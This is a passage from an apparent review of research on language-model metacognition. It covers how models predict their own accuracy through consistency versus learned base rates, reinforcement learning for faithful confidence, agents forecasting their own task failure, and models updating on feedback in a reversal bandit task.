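The trained models made this kind of mistake on unfamiliar questions. For example, when Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They stayed high on many questions where it reliably picked the same wrong answer. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, predictions followed accuracy (0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84). When models trained on arithmetic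 were tested on science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency again.

Yax and colleagues call the use of consistency "first-person" metacognition, because the model uses information about its own state. They call the use of accuracy "third-person", because the model has learned how well it does on a kind of question, which an outside observer could also learn. On this account, both sides of the dispute are partly right, because general knowledge about performance works best on questions similar to the training questions, and an internal signal becomes more useful on less similar ones. A stricter test of the internal signal would be to train a different model to predict the first model's consistency from the questions alone.

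Both kinds of metacognition could fail in a changing bandit. Just after a swap, a model that sticks with the old machine is consistent but wrong. Training on casino games might teach the model that a choice made just after a bad payoff is often a mistake. But this would be third-person knowledge, and it could mislead the model if the schedule or the spread of payoffs changed.

Training can also aim directly at consistency. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, wanted models to state a confidence that matches their internal uncertainty, which they estimate by checking how well repeated answers agree. During training, the model also predicts how well its stated confidence will match. The accuracy of this prediction is

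Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

which has the same form as the QSR for a single trial. If an answer's stated confidence matches better than average, the method multiplies that part of its influence on training by 1 + Z. The model therefore learns most from answers where its confidence was faithful and it knew so. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this improved results by up to 63 per cent.

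Faithful reports are easier to interpret, but they can still be wrong. If a model would choose the left machine in 19 of 20 repeated answers, a stated confidence of 95 per cent is faithful, even if the machines swapped two trials ago. In the casino game, this training might therefore make the reports better at predicting what the model will do next than whether its choice was right.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

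A long task gives a model more chances to detect that it is failing. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B model that carries out tasks in simulated environments, such as household chores described in text. At each step, the model chose an action and gave its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. A reward based on the QSR scored this confidence against the final outcome.

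After training on the household tasks, the model's average Brier score over all steps improved from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the exact reward. As Hathidara acknowledges, much of this improvement came from the model learning how rarely it succeeds. Only 5.7 per cent of steps belonged to successful attempts, so a model that reported 5.7 per cent confidence at every step would have scored 0.054.

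To see what else the model had learned, Hathidara had it attempt each task several times and compared its reports in three ways. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) for the first three steps.

| What the reports had to separate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of successful and failed attempts at any task | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Tasks with more and less success | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
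| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The model got better at recognising early on which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, except in text adventure games. In those games the gain was 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the whole attempt.

These results favour the explanation based on general knowledge of what is hard, at least for a small model after this kind of training. How far an attempt has progressed can mislead in the same way. In tests on recorded attempts, a formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output predicted success better than the trained confidence reports in two of the three environments.

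A reversal task has the same two layers. Choices just after a swap are harder than later ones, just as some tasks are harder than others, and choices made at the same point after a swap vary in quality, as attempts at one task do. Hathidara's method suggests a useful extra measure, comparing right choices only with wrong choices made the same number of trials after a swap. The thirty sessions recommended for each model would provide 570 choices at each position.

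### Learning from feedback

In all the quiz experiments, the model's knowledge of the subject stayed fixed. In the casino game, the model must also adjust its confidence as results come in, and some evidence suggests that models do this poorly. Liu, Gani and colleagues report that, in experiments by Cash and colleagues, people adjusted their confidence after seeing how well they had done, but models had trouble doing so. In experiments by Barkan and colleagues, models predicted their success on tasks better than chance, but their predictions did not improve as they became more familiar with the tasks.

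Wang also tested whether models changed their bets after feedback by comparing bets on questions related to the feedback with bets on unrelated questions. The difference was less than 0.1 for most of the 15 models and exactly zero for three. He concludes that the models' self-knowledge doesn't respond to feedback. A difference of exactly zero could also mean that a model always made the same bet, in which case its bets could not have shown anything it had learned.

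These failures concern feedback about the model's own ability, but the casino game mostly requires learning about the machines. A model can treat forty points from the left machine as evidence about that machine without knowing anything about its own past accuracy. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* distinguishes between drawing conclusions from evidence and choosing which evidence to collect. Longer reasoning greatly improved how well models did the first but only slightly improved the second. Collecting evidence matters little in the reversal task, so a model that reasons at length should do better there than its weak use of feedback on quizzes suggests.

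A modified Delegate Game could test whether a model can notice when its teammate gets worse and also recognise which questions it can answer itself. Nearly all of Ackerman's models delegated more questions when the teammate was better, so they can learn someone else's accuracy from a list of results. In the modified game, the teammate's accuracy would rise and fall without warning while the model kept seeing the results. The model would then be choosing between two arms, the teammate, whose odds of being right change over time, and itself, whose odds depend on what it knows.
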